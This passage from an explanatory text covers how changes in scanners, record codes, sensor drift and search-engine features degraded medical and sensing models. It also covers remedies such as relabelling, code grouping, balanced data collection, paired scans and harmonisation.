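| Chest X-ray, manufacturer "5" | 0.917 | 0.880 |
| Lung nodule CT, GE | 0.932 | 0.895 |
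| Lung nodule CT, other makes | 0.943 | 0.900 |
| Head and neck CT, GE | 0.942 | 0.928 |
| Head and neck CT, other makes | 0.943 | 0.924 |
| Throat cancer CT, GE | 0.749 | 0.738 |
| Throat cancer CT, Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.751 |

The largest loss is in the second row. The network trained on Siemens images did no better than guessing on prostate images from other makes, while the network trained on those makes reached 0.692. The images therefore contained information about tumours that the Siemens network could not use.

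The study by Guo and colleagues shows that changing the make of scanner can severely reduce a network's performance, but it is weak evidence that the loss is usually largest for MRI. Without the prostate dataset, the average loss for MRI would be about 0.03, close to the figure for CT, and would rest on a single breast dataset whose results varied widely between runs. The X-ray average also comes from one dataset. In a further experiment on prostate images, Guo and colleagues describe the Siemens network as the one that transferred well, which contradicts their main results. The study also compares different patients, who in the lung CT and prostate MRI datasets came from several hospitals, so the scanner may not be responsible for the whole loss.

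There are physical reasons to expect such a difference, though. Guo and colleagues suggest that CT loses less because its acquisition is more standardised. CT scanners measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays on a shared scale, where water is 0 and air is −1,000. Slice thickness, dose and reconstruction still vary, but water should have roughly the same value on every machine.

MRI has no such scale. For a common type of scan, the spin echo, the brightness of a tissue is roughly proportional to

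(1 − exp(−TR/T1)) × exp(−TE/T2)

TR (repetition time) and TE (echo time) are scan settings. T1 and T2 are tissue properties that describe how quickly the tissue's magnetisation recovers and fades after a radio pulse. Suppose tissue A has a T1 of 600 milliseconds and a T2 of 80, and tissue B has a T1 of 1,200 and a T2 of 120. With a TR of 500 and a TE of 15, A has a signal of 0.47 and B has 0.30, so A is brighter. With a TR of 4,000 and a TE of 100, A has 0.29 and B has 0.42, so B is brighter.

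Radiologists treat these as two different types of scan, but smaller differences in the same settings also change the contrast between tissues. The GE and Siemens scans in the breast MRI dataset had different distributions of these settings. Guo and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of all images to a standard range before training. Rescaling can correct a difference in overall brightness, but it cannot restore the original contrast between two tissues.

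They also tried two remedies on three of the datasets. Replacing 10% to 50% of the training images with images from the other group helped noticeably with prostate MRI but made little difference with CT. Adding random noise to the training images never helped the networks on the other group's scanners, and it made them worse on their own group's scanners.

### A second type of retinal scanner

A system for reading eye scans shows how much a repair can achieve when the inputs still contain the needed information. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It takes optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected infrared light to build a three-dimensional image of the retina, and recommends one of four options, from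 urgent referral to observation only.

The system first uses a segmentation network to assign each point in the scan to one of 15 classes, such as a retinal layer, a pocket of fluid or an image artefact. A classification network then bases its recommendation on this tissue map alone. To train the segmentation network, people outlined the tissues by hand in 877 scans, usually in about three of each scan's 128 slices. The classification network learned from the tissue maps of 14,884 scans, each labelled with the correct referral.

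On 997 new patients scanned with the same type of device, made by Topcon, the system gave the wrong recommendation in 5.5% of cases. The two best retina specialists were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% when they used only the scans. A one-stage version, which combined five networks that each went directly from scan to recommendation, was also wrong in 5.5% of cases, so dividing the task into stages did not reduce accuracy.

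The researchers then ran the unchanged system on scans of 116 patients from a different device, the Heidelberg Spectralis, and the error rate was 46.6%. The tissue maps showed that the errors arose because retinal structures look different in Spectralis scans, and the segmentation network had labeled them as additional layers. The system's five versions of this network produced very different maps of the Spectralis scans. A hospital could use such disagreement as a warning, because it is visible before anyone knows the correct diagnosis.

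To repair the system, people outlined tissues in 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans. The researchers retrained the segmentation network on these and the original 877 scans, but left the classification network unchanged. The system then made 4 errors in the same 116 patients, or 3.4%, which shows that nearly all the loss came from the segmentation stage. With so few patients, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the result does not show that the system became better on the new device than on the old one.

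A small test on a third device, the Zeiss Cirrus, had a similar but weaker result. The original system made ten errors on 61 scans (16.4%), and retraining it with just six outlined scans reduced the errors to six (9.8%). Chance could easily explain part of this improvement.

The repair required new labels, but they were much easier to obtain than referral decisions. A trained person can outline the tissue in a scan as soon as it is taken, but De Fauw and colleagues had to examine clinical records from after the scan to establish the correct referral for their test patients.

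The design also makes some shortcuts harder to learn. The classification network never receives the original pixels, so it cannot use a scanner's grain directly, although systematic errors in the tissue map could still reveal the device. But the network also cannot use diagnostic information that is missing from the map. De Fauw and colleagues warn that the approach may not work directly for diseases whose signs the map's 15 classes do not capture.

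### A hospital changes its record system

A change in software can make data unusable even if every bedside instrument stays the same. MIMIC-III is a public database of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In 2008 the hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision, which stored the same measurements under new codes. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

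In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues studied how this affected predictions. They used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012 to predict whether each patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days. The inputs were 181 laboratory results and vital signs, along with basic facts about the patient.

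In the raw version of the data, each code was a separate input. Records from the new system left all the old inputs empty, and the researchers' software filled the gaps and marked the values as not measured. A new patient's heart rate was in the record, but under a code that a model trained before 2008 did not use. The model therefore received the same input for that patient as for someone whose heart rate nobody had checked.

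To fix this, the researchers used expert knowledge to group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, then converted the values in each group to the same unit and averaged them. Both heart rate codes, for example, went into one group. For each test year, the researchers trained models on all earlier years and compared those using the original codes with those using the clinical concepts. The table gives the largest drop in AUC for predicting death, from the first test year, 2003, to the worst later year.

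| Model | Separate codes | Grouped by clinical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a neural network designed for missing values | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Hospitals also change their treatments and admit different patients over the years, so the codes may not explain every loss. But grouping the codes removed most of the loss in three of the four models, which is strong evidence that they were the main cause.

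The mapping required no information about who had died. Retraining with new outcomes was not enough by itself. The models that used separate codes were retrained every year on all earlier data, but most still did not recover quickly. GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of records from the new system. One likely reason is that patients recorded under the old codes still made up most of the training data.

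Automatic methods were less successful than the experts. Principal component analysis, which compresses many inputs into a smaller number of combinations, did worse than the raw codes. Using software to match the codes' written descriptions to a standard medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and GRU-D to some extent, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover.

Testing on all the years shuffled together, as is ordinarily done, would have hidden much of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues did this, the random forest with separate codes had an AUC of 0.82, but it averaged 0.76 when tested year by year on future patients. With grouped codes, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.85. Most researchers could not have run the year-by-year test, because the public database shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. Nestor and colleagues needed a special agreement to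 learn the true years.

The researchers' mapping is specific to this database, so another hospital would need its own. Grouping also discards detail. For example, the researchers put finger-prick, serum and whole-blood glucose measurements in one group, so a model can no longer use any difference between the methods. The discarded detail could be useful information or a trace of how staff treated the patient.

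### Sensors that change with age

Sensors can also change without anyone replacing them. An electronic nose identifies a gas from the pattern of responses across several chemical sensors, and those responses drift as the sensors age and residues contaminate them. *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012), by Alexander Vergara and colleagues, introduced a dataset for studying this drift. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012), it contains 13,910 measurements of six gases, taken with the same 16 sensors over 36 months and divided into ten batches ordered by time.

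Classifiers trained and tested within a single batch were 98.9% to 100% accurate in each of the first nine batches. This suggests that the sensors could still distinguish the gases after drifting, but that their response pattern for each gas had changed.

Zheng and Paiva (2021), in *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, tested what happens when no new labels are available. They scaled the data so that every feature in the first batch ranged from 0 to 1, trained a classifier on that batch, and applied it to the other nine. On the same scale, values in the second batch ranged from −57.8 to 2,624. Without correction, the classifier's accuracy dropped substantially over time.

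The simplest correction was to centre each batch by subtracting its average from every feature. This kept accuracy at 70–75% for 18 months, until the sixth batch, and was the best method tested on batches 4 to 7. After that it performed much worse.

Centring can work for a while and then fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sensor reads 10 for gas A and 20 for gas B, and a batch contains equal numbers of both. The average is 15, so the centred readings are −5 and +5. If drift adds 8 to every reading, the average rises to 23 and the centred readings stay the same. But if the sensor loses half its sensitivity and reads 5 and 10, the centred readings become −2.5 and +2.5. They also change if the mix of gases changes. In a batch with 80% gas A, the average is 12 and the centred readings are −2 and +8, even though the sensor has not drifted. The clinic that holds its recall rate constant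 while its patients change makes a similar mistake.

Zheng and Paiva also tried *self-training*, in which a classifier labels the new data and then retrains on its most confident answers. It did worse than no correction, even when they kept only answers with at least 99% confidence, apparently because retraining reinforced the classifier's errors. Two more complex methods, which look for combinations of features that the drift has not affected, did better than no correction, but they chose the settings for these methods by checking accuracy on the later batches, which an operator without labels could not do.

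Reliable repairs generally use new labels. Vergara and colleagues weighted and combined classifiers trained at different times, which requires measurements of known gases from each period. *Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (2015) reports accuracy of up to 91.86% on the same dataset with a method that uses some labelled samples from the drifted batch. In *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) note that engineers still often recalibrate with labelled data because it reliably restores performance. They propose a method that adapts to each new measurement without labels, since labelling is a severe burden for sensors in the field.

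The evidence for all these methods is narrow. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) calls the 2012 dataset the only one its authors know of that fully represents the problem in a practical setting. Results from one set of 16 sensors may not apply to other sensors.

Drift can also create a spurious correlation. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examines a different dataset, which Vergara and colleagues published in 2013. It contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The recordings of each gas were clustered in time, often weeks apart from those of other gases, so the sensors' state on a given day was a clue to which gas was being recorded.

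Each recording began 20 seconds before any gas was released. A classifier that used only the first tenth of a second was still right 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Subtracting each sensor's starting value, a standard correction, brought accuracy at the start down to chance. But accuracy was clearly above chance again after five seconds, because drift within each recording also differed between the blocks.

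Dennler and colleagues then selected three gases recorded close together in time and left out the sensors that had drifted most. After they subtracted the starting values, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas was released, then slowly rose to just over 60%. At least 17 publications had used the full dataset to test methods of identifying gases, and their results were probably too high. The near-perfect results within batches of the 2012 dataset could have the same weakness if its gases were also recorded in blocks.

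### A search engine as an instrument

Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. It aimed to predict the official figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically arrives about two weeks late. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. David Lazer and colleagues analysed the failure a year later in *The Parable of Google Flu*.

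The model had relied on spurious correlations from the start. Lazer and colleagues call its first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match only because they follow the seasons. The engineers removed obvious ones, such as searches about high school basketball, but the model still missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season.

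After updating the model in 2009, Google changed the search engine itself. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun to suggest related search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both features could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The search engine was part of how the model measured flu, and Google's engineers were changing it to improve their main product. From August 2011 to September 2013, the model's flu estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

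The evidence that these features caused the errors is indirect. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold, which the new features would encourage, rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the 45 terms in its model, so outsiders could not check how the features affected them. Alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13, a common alternative explanation, may have contributed by leading healthy people to search for flu. But it does not explain why the estimates had been too high since 2011, or why the model had coped with earlier flu scares.

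A single correction, like the new thresholds in Aberdeen, would not have been enough because the size and direction of the error varied with the time of year. Lazer and colleagues instead combined Google's estimates with the latest available CDC figures and continually adjusted for recent errors. The average error was 0.486 for Google's estimates alone, 0.311 for a simple projection from the old CDC figures, and 0.232 for the combination. Adding the searches improved the projection, so they still contained some information about flu. But the projection was more accurate than Google's model even without searches, so routinely comparing the two would have exposed the problem early.

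### Which repairs needed new labels

| Case | What changed | Repair | New labels for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | Type of scanner | Retrain the segmentation network | Tissue outlines in 152 scans, but no referral decisions |
| Intensive care records | Codes for the same measurements | Group the codes by clinical meaning | None |
| Gas sensors | Response of each sensor | Train new classifiers as the sensors drift | Measurements of known gases from each period |
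| Google Flu Trends | Search engine and the way people used it | Combine with recent official figures | New CDC figures every week |

The amount of labelling depended largely on whether anyone knew how the new inputs corresponded to the old ones. At the Boston hospital, experts could recognise heart rate under either code, so they could write down the translation. Nobody could write a formula that turns a Spectralis scan into a Topcon scan, but people could identify the same tissues in both, and the segmentation network learned the translation from the outlines they drew. Neither approach worked for the gas sensors, because each sensor had drifted in its own way and a person cannot recognise a gas from a resistance reading. Engineers had to measure known gases again. With Google Flu Trends, the relationship between searches and illness had changed, and only new figures on illness could show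 how.

Some new labels are also much harder to get than others. The CDC already produced its figures every week, so Google could have used them for free. Exposing a few sensors to known gases is easy in a laboratory, but Zheng and Paiva point out that companies now install too many sensors to clean and recalibrate each one frequently. A confirmed diagnosis can take years, as in the screening programmes that count a woman as healthy only after a later clear screen.

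A translation cannot restore information that the new instrument fails to record. Before paying for one, a hospital can ask experts to interpret a sample of the new data. At Moorfields, five retina specialists were wrong about 1.7% to 3.4% of the Spectralis patients. This made a repair worth trying, although the specialists also had clinical notes and photographs of the retina, so the scans alone may not have been enough. If experts cannot interpret the new data, and a model trained on them also does poorly, the hospital probably needs to change the instrument or its settings.

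## Collecting data across instruments

A model can learn a shortcut through the instrument only if the instrument predicts the label in the training data. Data collectors can often prevent this by controlling which cases go to which instrument. This guards against shortcuts that fail when the instrument changes, but a new detector can still shift or blur the signal. Recording the same cases on several instruments helps with those problems too.

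### Assigning cases at random

The strongest protection is to assign each case to an instrument at random. Suppose the hospital in the worked example randomly assigns half of its patients to each scanner. In the causal diagram, this removes every arrow into the scanner. Except by chance, the scanner is then unrelated to the disease, the patient's age, the referring department and anything else that existed before the scan, including things nobody recorded.

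Chance correlations between machine and label tend to be larger in small datasets. With *n* patients, the share whose machine matches their label will usually be within 1/√n of one half, or between 40% and 60% for 100 patients and between 49% and 51% for 10,000. If the disease is rare, the number of sick patients matters more than the total. With only 20 sick patients, there is about a 12% chance that one of the two machines is used for 14 or more of them.

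Hospitals often cannot assign patients to machines at random, because an unstable patient may need the portable one. They could still randomise the patients who can safely use either machine, though the data would not represent the sickest patients. Randomising is easier once a sample has left the body. A laboratory can assign glass slides to scanners or blood tubes to analysers at random without affecting anyone's care. It can also randomise the order of measurements, which would have prevented the link between sensor drift and gas that Dennler and colleagues found in the wind-tunnel recordings.

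### Crossing instruments with diagnoses

If collectors cannot randomly assign cases to instruments, they can select cases so that the proportion of positives is the same for every instrument. This is called *crossing*. The total number of cases can differ between instruments. For example, one scanner can supply 3,000 images and another 300, as long as 20% of the images from each scanner show the disease.

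*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, the study of soft-tissue tumours mentioned earlier, includes a crossed collection. The researchers chose one tumour of each of 14 types and cut 30 thin sections from each. They sent one section of every tumour to each of 30 British hospital laboratories for staining, then scanned the returned slides on three makes of scanner. The collection contains 1,243 of the 1,260 possible images, so neither the laboratory nor the scanner is a useful clue to the type of tumour. But each type comes from a single patient, so a model trained only on these images could learn to recognise the patients instead of the diseases.

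Crossing also leaves a gap that random assignment would close. In this invented dataset, half of the patients on each machine are sick, and so are half of the patients in each age group:

| | Older, sick | Older, healthy | Younger, sick | Younger, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Machine B | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |

The machine and the age group together predict the disease well, though neither does alone. A model that flags older patients on machine A and younger patients on machine B is right 80% of the time, and it could learn to do this because many medical images show roughly how old a patient is. To remove this clue, collectors would need 250 patients for each combination of machine, age group and disease status. Each further variable multiplies the number of combinations, and collectors can only balance variables they know about.

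### Balancing after collection

Researchers who receive a finished dataset can still balance it by discarding cases or by giving them different weights in training. Suppose 1,000 cases come from the hospital in the worked example, where the machine matches the label 90% of the time:

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine +1 | 450 | 50 |
| Machine −1 | 50 | 450 |

Discarding cases until every cell has 50 leaves only 200 of the 1,000. Reweighting keeps them all and multiplies each case's contribution to the loss by

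weight = P(Y) · P(D) / P(Y, D)

The common combinations get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, and the rare ones get 0.25/0.05, or 5. In the weighted data, the machine no longer predicts the label.

Weighting makes training less reliable, because a few cases now count for so much. A standard measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 360, so for estimating an average, the weighted data are about as informative as 360 equally weighted cases. It would be only 40 if the machine matched the label 99% of the time. If the match were perfect, two cells would be empty, and weighting could not fill them. A large network may also memorise the few heavily weighted cases instead of learning what they have in common.

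Balancing is weaker than crossing for this reason, and like crossing it covers only the variables on record.

### How much balance is enough

The worked example shows how much each degree of balance would protect the model. The third column gives the model's accuracy in the hospital today, where the machine still matches the label for 90% of patients. The last column gives its accuracy after the replacement described earlier, when every image looks like one from machine +1.

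| Training cases in which machine matches label | Weight on *D* | Accuracy, old machines | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.197 | 93.0% | 72.1% |
| 75% | 1.099 | 91.3% | 80.7% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 87.6% | 83.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Moving from 90% to 75% recovers 8.6 of the 12 points of accuracy that the association would otherwise take away after a replacement. It recovers most of the loss because it halves the weight on *D*, and the loss grows roughly with the square of that weight. Complete balance recovers the other 3.4 points. A hospital might resist complete balance, though, because the table shows that it lowers accuracy on the current machines by almost nine points, while moving to 75% lowers it by less than two.

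Partial balance also requires far fewer new cases than full balance. If the hospital starts with 1,000 cases, 100 of which go against the pattern, it needs 200 more of that kind to lower the share that follows the pattern from 90% to 75%, 500 to lower it to 60%, and 800 to lower it to 50%. The added cases are sick patients from the machine used mostly for healthy ones, and healthy patients from the machine used mostly for sick ones.

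These figures describe the best possible model for each dataset. If the device trace is easier for a real network to learn than the disease, the network may need more closely balanced data to get the same protection.

### More data and more hospitals

Collecting more ordinary cases from the same hospital does not change the best weight on *D*, because the new cases have the same association. A dataset of 100,000 cases contains 10,000 that go against the pattern, compared with 100 in a dataset of 1,000, but these reduce the association only if researchers use them to balance the rest.

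Adding hospitals can create an association between machine and disease where there was none. Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 images, 300 of them from sick patients, with the same disease rate on each of its two machines. Hospital B then adds 1,000 images from a third machine, and 50 show the disease. An image from either of hospital A's machines is now six times as likely to show the disease as one from hospital B. Zech and colleagues had this problem when they combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Adding a third and fourth hospital would not average it out, since a model can learn a separate disease rate for each.

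Researchers can equalise the share of sick patients at the two hospitals by discarding records. They could lower hospital A's share to 5% by discarding 263 of its 300 sick patients' records, or raise hospital B's to 30% by discarding 833 of its 950 healthy patients' records. They could reweight the data instead, but this would reduce the effective sample size.

More varied sources can still make a model more robust, as the study of sarcomas (cancers of soft tissue and bone) found. Its researchers trained classifiers for the 14 tumour types on 835 slides that one London hospital had stained and scanned. They used embeddings from six pathology foundation models and from ResNet50, an older network without pathology pretraining. On new slides from the same hospital, average accuracy across the tumour types was 93.9% with UNI-v2 and 82.1% with ResNet50. On 813 slides from the hospital's archive,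 most of which other laboratories had stained, these figures fell to 84.2% and 46.6%.

The researchers then added 121 slides from this second group to the training data, making up about 13% of the total. Accuracy on the 813 slides rose significantly with ResNet50 and three of the foundation models, including UNI-v2. For the other three, the change was small enough to be due to chance. Three of the improved classifiers became slightly worse on the original hospital's slides.

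This is good evidence that adding a few varied slides can help a lot, but only for staining, because all the added slides came from the same make of scanner. In a separate experiment in the study, the researchers scanned eight cases of each tumour type on three scanners, trained one classifier on each scanner's images, and tested all three on images from an Aperio scanner. The classifiers generally did best when their training images also came from the Aperio. With TITAN and UNI-v2, the scanner made little difference. The experiment didn't test whether adding a few slides from a second scanner would have removed the difference for the other models.

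### What to record for each case

Nobody can cross or balance instruments without knowing which one measured each case. Collectors should therefore store at least these details with every measurement:

| Record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Serial number of the device | Differences between two machines of the same model |
| Software version | Changes in image processing, such as the update in Aberdeen |
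| Settings, including exposure, filter and compression | Changes in how staff use the same machine |
| Service events, such as repairs, new parts and recalibration | Sudden shifts on one machine with the same software |
| Source, including hospital, department and reason for the test | Which patients went to which machine, and why |

They also need the date and time of each measurement, to match it to the service history. Medical image files often hold several of these details in the header, but converting the files to an ordinary picture format usually discards them. Copying the fields before conversion and keeping the original file is safest. The details should stay out of the model's inputs, because the model could use them as a shortcut even more easily than the traces in the image.

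It also helps if each data field records only one fact. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, each tissue source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, so the code alone identifies the cancer type. To check whether an institution supplied samples of several cancers, a researcher must first work out which codes belong to it.

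### The same tissue on several scanners

In *paired recordings*, people measure the same subject or object on two or more instruments, as in the PairCams photographs. A patient's disease is the same within each pair, so any difference between the recordings must come from the instruments or from the act of measuring twice.

Pairing makes small differences much easier to measure. Suppose engineers want to know, to within 0.1, how much a new detector adds to *x*, the true sign in the worked example. If different patients go to the old and new detectors, the engineers need about 1,540 in each group, because patients vary so much. If they instead measure the same patients on both detectors, they need only about 31, assuming that repeated measurements of one patient on one detector have a standard deviation of 0.2.

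In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) built a paired dataset of this kind for pathology. They scanned 48 slides of stained tissue on each of five scanners from four manufacturers. From each slide they took ten square regions, 0.8 millimetres on a side, and aligned the five images of each region. This produced 480 samples and 2,400 images.

When the researchers plotted the colours and embeddings of all the images together, the five scanners overlapped so much that they seemed to differ little. They then chose one scanner as a reference and, for each piece of tissue, subtracted its values from the other scanners' values. This removed the differences between tissues that had hidden the differences between scanners. The scanners now formed clearly separate groups in the embeddings, and all but one stood apart from the reference in colour. A hospital that compares the average image before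 and after replacing a scanner could miss a change in the same way.

PLISM, another paired dataset, varies the stain as well as the scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning*, which used it for training, describes it as a set of slides carrying small samples of 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. The resulting 91 large images are aligned at the same 16,278 locations. For any one stain, all seven scanners recorded the same physical section of tissue. But each stain needed its own section, and neighbouring sections don't contain exactly the same cells, so comparisons between scanners are cleaner than those between stains.

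Glass slides are an easy case because a laboratory can scan them again at any time. A second X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, usually without any medical benefit, and the patient may also lie in a different position or breathe differently. Comparing software versions doesn't require a second exposure if the hospital keeps the detector's raw data and the manufacturer provides both versions, because engineers can process the same data with each. In a case like the one in Aberdeen, they could then measure the shift before installing the update.

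Paired scans also have limits that more scanning would not remove. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) notes that rescanning finished slides does not test differences in staining, cutting or preparing the tissue. It also notes that SCORPION contains no clinical grades or patient identifiers. Researchers can therefore check whether a model gives the same answer on all five scanners, but not whether the answer is correct. The 480 samples come from only 48 slides, so they vary much less than samples from 480 separate patients would.

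### Training models to agree across scanners

The simplest way to use the idea of pairing in training is to penalise a model for changing its answer when only the appearance of the image has changed. The training method that Ryu and colleagues propose, SimCons, minimises

total loss = task loss + λ · disagreement

where *disagreement* measures how far the model's output for an image differs from its output for an altered copy, and λ sets how much this matters. The altered copies are artificial. SCORPION's real pairs served only as the test.

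The models were trained on images from two of the five scanners to divide tissue into cancer, the connective tissue around it, and background. The researchers measured agreement with the *Dice score*, which is twice the area of overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The average score between scanners was 84.9% for a model trained without changes in colour or style. It rose to 88.1% when the training images included copies with altered styles, and to 90.3% when the researchers also penalised disagreement. The altered copies accounted for more than half of the gain.

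A model's predictions will also agree perfectly between scanners if it gives the same answer for every image. Ryu and colleagues found that agreement kept rising as they increased λ, but accuracy began to fall once λ exceeded 0.3. Agreement between scanners is therefore worth reporting only together with accuracy.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, trained on real pairs. Their task was to predict from a slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the *EGFR* gene, which affects the choice of drugs. They scanned 323 specimens on six scanners and used 54 of them to teach a small network, placed after a fixed foundation model, to ignore the scanner. This network minimises

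(1 − α) · d(same specimen, different scanners)² + α · max(0, r − d(different specimens, same scanner))²

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings. The first term pulls images of the same specimen together. The second pushes different specimens apart until they are at least *r* from each other, which stops the network from placing every image at the same point. Both terms work against a scanner shortcut.

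The researchers tested the result on 224 other specimens. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of its six scores by the absolute value of their mean, then averaged these ratios across specimens. A lower average means the scores agree better.

| Foundation model | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, with pairs | Variation, ordinary training | Variation, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
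| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Variation fell for every model, by 8% to 69%, and no model became worse at ranking the specimens. But these percentages are only a rough guide to how many patients would get a more consistent result, because the measure depends on the average score as well as the spread. For example, scores of 1 and 2 give a variation of 0.33, and adding 3 to both reduces it to 0.11 without bringing them closer together.

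In the same study, training with three types of scanner reduced variation across all six by 27%, and the gains levelled off at five types. The best combinations always included a Hamamatsu scanner and the Leica GT450, while the worst most often paired two Leica models. A team that can afford only a few scanners should therefore choose ones that differ as much as possible.

*Contrastive fine-tuning* changes the foundation model itself rather than adding a network for one task, so every later classifier can benefit. Each training step uses tiles from 900 locations in PLISM, captured with two combinations of scanner and stain. The model has to match a tile from one combination to the tile of the same location among the 900 from the other. Those 900 tiles share the same scanner and stain, so the model must rely on the tissue to tell them apart. The training adjusts fewer than 5% of the model's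 parameters and needs no diagnoses.

The method was tested on two scanners and three stains that were kept out of training. Before the method was applied, seven foundation models found the matching tile among 256 candidates 75–98% of the time across scanners and 56–83% of the time across stains. Afterwards, they found it more than 99% of the time across scanners and 88–93% of the time across stains. However, the test used the same pieces of tissue as training, so results on 38 other classification tasks are better evidence of general usefulness. On those tasks, the AUC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

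The researchers used the PathoROB robustness index to choose which version of each model to keep, so the gains on that index are not fully independent evidence of robustness.

However, calibration worsened for four of the seven models. On one set of tasks built from The Cancer Genome Atlas, performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points. The models may have stopped using hospital traces that had helped them in that collection, or may have lost real information about the tissue. The researchers say they cannot tell from their experiments which happened. A test could distinguish the two explanations if every hospital supplied every type of cancer in the same proportion.

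*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports larger gains in robustness for some models. The researchers grouped lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals by the similarity of their Phikon-v2 embeddings. They then measured how well the groups matched the hospitals and the presence of cancer, using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Before fine-tuning, the groups matched the hospitals (0.46) but not the presence of cancer (0.00). Three of the hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their images formed a single cloud. After fine-tuning, the groups matched the presence of cancer (0.67) but not the hospitals (0.01). The preprint does not explain how the fine-tuning works, however, so other researchers cannot repeat it.

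### Is the scanner's effect just an offset?

If changing scanners shifted every embedding by the same amount, no training would be necessary to correct for it. Suppose one piece of tissue has the embedding (2, 5) on the old scanner and (3, 4) on the new one, and another has (6, 1) and (7, 0). The shift is (+1, −1) both times, so engineers could estimate it from a few pairs and subtract it from all the new scanner's embeddings.

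*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* found some support for this idea. Its researchers plotted the embeddings of 225 PLISM tiles, once for each of the seven scanners. The clouds of points had similar shapes and seemed to differ mostly in position, which suggested a nearly linear offset. But the plot showed only two of the embeddings' many dimensions. After studying how well different layers of a model match tissue across scanners, the researchers concluded that correcting the final embeddings could reduce the shift but not remove it.

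Hou and Huang measured how well such corrections work. They used two small pathology encoders, learned each correction from part of SCORPION and tested it on other slides. The table shows the average distance between a region's embedding and its embedding on a reference scanner, so lower is better.

| Encoder and scanner | No correction | Subtract average shift | Linear map | SlideRuler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
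| Prost40M, scanner in the training pairs | 18.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Prost40M, new scanner | 18.7 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| DistillPath, scanner in the training pairs | 17.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| DistillPath, new scanner | 17.6 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 14.7 |

Subtracting the average shift removed 39% of the distance for one encoder and 21% for the other. For a new scanner, the researchers had to use the average shift of the other scanners, which removed only 15% and 10%. The scanner's effect is therefore partly an offset, but most of the distance remains after subtracting it. Some of what remains may come from imperfect alignment of the images.

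The linear map also allows the shift to depend on the tissue. It had the lowest average for Prost40M, but on new scanners it moved about 20% of the regions noticeably further from the reference. SlideRuler, the method that Hou and Huang propose, did this to only 3%. It compares other regions of the same slide with similar tissue from the reference scanner and uses the difference to predict the shift. It doesn't require information about which scanner made the image. But most of its benefit came from what the scanners have in common, and only 6–9% from using the same slide.

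Hou and Huang caution that a smaller distance doesn't show that a diagnosis would stay the same. A correction can also remove differences that matter for the disease.

### Harmonisation without pairs

Many studies have no pairs, because each patient visited only one hospital. Researchers can then try *statistical harmonisation*, which estimates how measurements differ between scanners and removes the difference. The most common method, ComBat, treats a measurement *y* as

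y = a + b · (diagnosis, age and so on) + shift + scale · noise

Each scanner has its own shift and scale. ComBat estimates them from the data, then subtracts the shift and divides the remaining noise by the scale. Its model also includes a term for biological covariates, to avoid removing real biological differences along with the scanner's effect.

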